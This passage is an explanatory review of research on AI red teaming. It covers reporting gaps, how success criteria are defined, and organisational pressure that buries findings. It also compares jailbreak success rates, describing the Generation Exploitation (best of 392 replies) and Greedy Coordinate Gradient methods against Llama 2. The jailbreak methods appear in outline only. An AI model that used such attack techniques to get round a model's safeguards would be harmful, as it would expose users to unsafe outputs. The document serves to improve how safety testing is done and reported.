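All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. This is good evidence that red teaming can find new problems, although an exercise that found nothing would be less likely to be reported in the news. None of the exercises led the developer to withhold the model. They all date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show what developers do now.

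Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave a crowd both open instructions and plenty of time. Crowds with little time tend to repeat attacks that work quickly, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. A longer exercise might cover more harms, but it would need experts to judge the results.

The research papers differed just as much in their assumptions about the attacker. Some assumed that an attacker can only type prompts, and others that an attacker can also poison the training data or run a copy of the model without its safety training. A US presidential order of the time mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying who should do it or how to report the results. Even companies experienced in red teaming asked NIST for more concrete guidance.

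Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. Their evidence supports the view that a developer's claim to have "red-teamed" a model means very little without the details. They don't claim that red teaming itself is worthless, and their evidence wouldn't support that.

### Harms that people agree on and harms they dispute

The review sorts the papers by whether people agree about the risks studied. A *consentive* risk is one that people define the same way and consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data or writing a phishing email. A *dissentive* risk is one whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 studied dissentive risks, 19 studied consentive risks, 14 studied both and two studied neither.

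The distinction affects how a team writes its success criteria. The table applies it to two of the shop's tests.

| | Revealing another customer's address | Telling an offensive joke |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Consentive | Dissentive |
| Success criterion | The reply contains an address that the testers planted | The reply breaks a written definition of "offensive" that includes examples |
| Judge | A script | Several people, including members of the groups concerned |
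| Result to report | The number of leaks | The number of violations, and how often the judges disagreed |

For the joke, the team has to decide whose values count. Feffer and colleagues note that one published benchmark measures alignment with Chinese values, while others mostly reflect those of the English-speaking or Western world. A shop that sells in several countries may need several definitions. A definition can also be precise but bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two judges would give the same score, but the score wouldn't measure safety.

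The boundary between the two kinds is less clear than the definitions suggest, and Feffer and colleagues accept that real risks lie on a spectrum. They treat private data as a consentive risk and instructions for building a bomb as a dissentive one, partly because similar information is on Wikipedia. But the shop's chatbot should tell a customer her own address and must not tell it to a fraudster, so the criterion has to specify who is asking as well as what the reply contains.

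They also argue that researchers have put too much effort into dissentive risks and too little into harms that are unacceptable everywhere. The count of papers is weak support for this, because half of the search terms contained "jailbreak", and jailbreak studies often use disputed requests such as the one about bombs. People can also disagree about where hate speech begins and still agree that it does serious damage. The distinction is more useful for deciding how to judge a test than for deciding which harms to test first.

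### The question bank

Feffer and colleagues wrote about 40 questions to make exercises easier to plan and compare. The table lists some of them, with invented answers for the shop.

| Phase | Questions | Example answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Which version is under test, and with what safeguards? What is the threat model? How much risk is acceptable? Who is on the team, and what might they overlook? | The finished chatbot with its filters on. A fraudster with several accounts. No unjustified refunds. Nobody on the team has worked in customer service. |
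| During | Do the testers' resources match the adversary's? Is there a time limit? What instructions, access and tools do the testers have? | One week, five accounts and permission to post reviews. |
| After | Who sees the report, and when? What did the exercise cost? Did it meet its criteria? Who will make the repairs, and how will anyone check them? | The payments engineer sees urgent findings the same day, and a different tester checks the repair. |

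The questions about the team and the repairs are probably the most useful additions to an ordinary test plan. The shop's answer about customer service, for instance, shows whom to recruit next. Feffer and colleagues also want every report to state what resources the exercise used, whether it met its goals, what repairs followed and what other evaluations the same system has had.

The bank is a starting point, and testing it and writing a rubric for grading the answers are left to later work. Without a rubric, a team could answer every question badly and still appear thorough. The bank also contains almost no statistics. Kaur offers a complementary template for reporting a test that found no failures. Most of its 22 fields are numerical, including one for how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe.

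### Failures outside the model

Both tools require something to test. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that waiting until then is often too late. They describe red teaming as originally a way of questioning plans, as when Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after the Yom Kippur War of 1973. They think AI developers have narrowed the practice to finding flaws in finished models, and so miss failures that come from the surrounding software, the users or the organisation.

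One review recommends red teaming both the model (the micro level) and the whole system (the macro level). Macro-level red teaming covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the shop would ask whether a chatbot needs the power to pay refunds at all. At design, it would ask whether employees could notice a wave of false refunds and stop it. If the shop decided that only employees may pay refunds, many of the attacks in its test plan would become irrelevant.

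Majumdar and colleagues make an argument rather than report a survey or an experiment, so they can't show how often model-only testing misses something important. But there is other evidence that it does. Microsoft's red team found a serious flaw in an outdated video component, which no test of the model would have revealed. Commenters to NIST, including OpenAI and Mozilla, also recommended evaluating both the model and the system.

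The proposal would make "red teaming" even vaguer than the usage Feffer and colleagues criticised, because the term would include a meeting about whether to build a product. A developer could hold the meeting, run no attacks and truthfully report that it had red-teamed the product. The shop could avoid this by recording its design review and its attack tests under separate names.

### Why a finding may not change the product

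For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited the interviewees through social networks and through other participants. More than half had less than a year's experience.

Red teaming usually came late. Eleven participants said testing began after the software had been built, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a missed deadline. One participant, who tested weather-prediction software, said his team got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI. The managers became angry and ordered the team to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture. Another participant said his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should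 let the defenders win, to save trouble later.

Red teams also had little power within their organisations. One project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another relied on four part-time interns. At most of the companies, testers who had to look at disturbing material had no formal psychological support. One participant said her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Such conditions could affect the results as well as the testers, since junior or distressed testers may find it harder to insist on a fix.

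Sometimes the organisation defined success so narrowly that a test couldn't reveal much. One participant, who tested a government chatbot, was given a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would notice only the worst. Such a company could pass every test on its list and still ignore harms that the regulator hadn't named.

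Ren and colleagues can show how findings get lost, but they can't show from 17 interviews how often it happens. The participants all worked in one country, where official lists of sensitive terms influence what companies test. Most described events from the tester's side, and a manager might have had a good reason, unknown to the tester, for stopping a test. The recommended remedies, including testing throughout development and research with real users, seem sensible, but the study didn't try them.

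Feffer and colleagues suggest a related reason why none of the six exercises they reviewed stopped a release. Internal teams have conflicts of interest, and external teams often have no power to delay a product. A shop could deal with this before testing starts by naming the person who can delay the launch and the result that would require it. The shop may need to choose someone else if that person also runs sales, because they would have a conflict of interest.

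### When two success rates can be compared

If the shop's managers accept that the chatbot needs a repair, they will want to know whether the new version is safer than the old one, and may compare its attack success rate with a published figure. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate comparable quantities (*conceptual coherence*), and each must measure its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). A medical trial that compared survival after two years on one drug with survival after three years on another would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

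Their main example is the earlier comparison between a single try and 392 tries. It comes from a study by Huang and colleagues, who tested two jailbreak methods on the open model Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, scored 89 per cent, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31 per cent. The procedures were very different:

1. Generation Exploitation sent each harmful request under 49 settings and collected eight replies for each setting, or 392 in all. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and the judge assessed that one.
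2. Greedy Coordinate Gradient refined its prompt over 500 steps. The researchers then collected a single reply to the final prompt, and the judge assessed it.

The 89 per cent figure is based on the best of 392 replies and the 31 per cent figure on only one, so the gap doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 prompts that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produced as it ran and count a request as broken if any of them worked.

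Adjusting the 31 per cent afterwards cannot correct the comparison, because the effect of extra tries depends on how the chance of success varies across requests, as it does with repeated attacks on agents. The next table uses ten invented requests.

| | Two requests always succeed, eight never do | Each request succeeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with one reply | 20% | 20% |
| Share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies | 20% | Almost 100% |

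Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20 per cent at all but the most random settings. With 49 replies, it rose as the settings became more random, because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working. Most of the apparent gain from changing the settings came from counting the best of many replies. The shop should therefore store the result of every attempt to be able to recalculate the rate however a later comparison requires.

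Even the definition of the rate varies between reviews. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines it as the share of inputs that produce a jailbroken response. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published rates usually give the share of attack goals achieved. If the shop tried each of 100 goals ten times and succeeded 50 times across 40 goals, its rate would be 5 per cent by the first definition and 40 per cent by the second.

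Srivastava and colleagues at the technology company Infosys reviewed automated red teaming. They followed PRISMA, a standard for reporting how reviewers find, screen and exclude studies. Their search was probably too broad, because it also returned collections of ordinary images, including handwritten digits, that aren't directly related to red teaming. A systematic search lets readers see how reviewers chose their studies, but it can't make the success rates in those studies comparable.

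Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rate can change from one session to the next and recommend repeating the test. They also report an experiment by Eiras and colleagues in which changing the style of the output shifted, by up to 24 percentage points, the share of harmful replies that an automated judge missed. If a repair also makes the shop's chatbot more polite, the judge might catch fewer of its harmful replies, and the chatbot would look safer even if it weren't.

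A comparison that meets both conditions can still be too small. Kaur considers a repair that halves a harm rate of 1 per cent. A team needs about 3,679 independent prompts for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only about 23 per cent. Showing that a single version meets a 1 per cent standard takes only the 299 failure-free attempts calculated earlier.

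### Whether exploration should follow a standard

Some practitioners object to calls for fixed questions and comparable measurements, arguing that exploratory testing loses its value when standardised. Wood and Duggan, cited by Feffer and colleagues, wrote about computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities. Majumdar and colleagues accept that teams could structure and automate much of what they now call red teaming, but say that true red teaming needs "an alchemist mindset".

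The interviews in *Organization Matters* support the objection. A tester at a social media company said his team discussed only the keywords on its assigned list and had no broader goal. Srivastava and colleagues add that defences often do well on familiar tests and much worse on new kinds of jailbreak. If every team followed the same script, developers could prepare for it.

A standard for what testers record need not restrict which attacks they try. Most of the question bank covers the version tested, the testers and their access, the time spent and the follow-up. A tester can try whatever she likes and still write down that she spent six hours on the refund function and never looked at the reviews. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt exploratory work from their conditions, since an example of a failure can be valuable without a success rate.

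The objection is stronger against the bank's question about which specific vulnerability the exercise aims to find. A tester who is exploring can't answer it in advance, and a manager who insists on an answer will probably get a familiar vulnerability. Feffer and colleagues recognise this problem. Anthropic and Google DeepMind faced the same trade-off between open and assigned instructions. The shop could leave the question blank for open sessions and require an answer only for tests meant to produce a rate.

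Wood and Duggan's worry about openness is harder to answer. If every finding went into a public report, an employer would have a reason to discourage testers from finding much. The employer could instead keep the full log private and publish a summary that lists the areas nobody tested. The reviews don't compare free and standardised exploration of the same system, so the objection rests on experience, and nobody knows how many findings testers would miss by following a standard.

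### Separate findings and repeated claims

The reviews often agree, but some cite each other. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), by Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues at the bank Capital One, cites Feffer and colleagues for the claim that the field lacks consensus on scope, structure and evaluation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the same claim in almost the same words, and *Organization Matters* cites Feffer and colleagues on the lack of clear guidelines. Counting these as four independent studies would overstate the evidence.

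| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | Who repeats or extends it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and developers don't agree on what red teaming involves | Feffer and colleagues' exercises and papers, and a review by the Software Engineering Institute | Purpura and colleagues, Majumdar and colleagues, *Organization Matters* |
| Public reports omit basic details | Feffer and colleagues' six exercises, and Kaur's check of nine developers' documents | |
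| Studies often leave success undefined | Wan and colleagues' review of 76 papers, and Chouldechova and colleagues' reading of jailbreak studies | |
| Fixed tests make defences look stronger than they are | Experiments with adaptive attacks, including those of Nasr and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |

The two sources for the first claim are not fully independent. Srivastava and colleagues summarise the Software Engineering Institute's report, which compared the literature on AI red teaming with that on computer security and found the AI literature fragmented, with little threat modelling. The institute is part of Carnegie Mellon, and one of Feffer's co-authors has an address there.

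The second claim has better support. In a preliminary check of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Feffer and colleagues had looked at whether documents omitted other details, such as costs and examples of harmful output. Both samples include the documentation for Claude 2, but Kaur and Feffer's group made their own checks and reached similar conclusions.

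Some of the agreement between reviews is only about expert opinion. Feffer and colleagues and *Organization Matters* cite the same survey, in which 98 per cent of experts supported external red teams for developers of the most advanced AI. The survey records what experts want developers to do, and can't show whether external red teams make a product safer.
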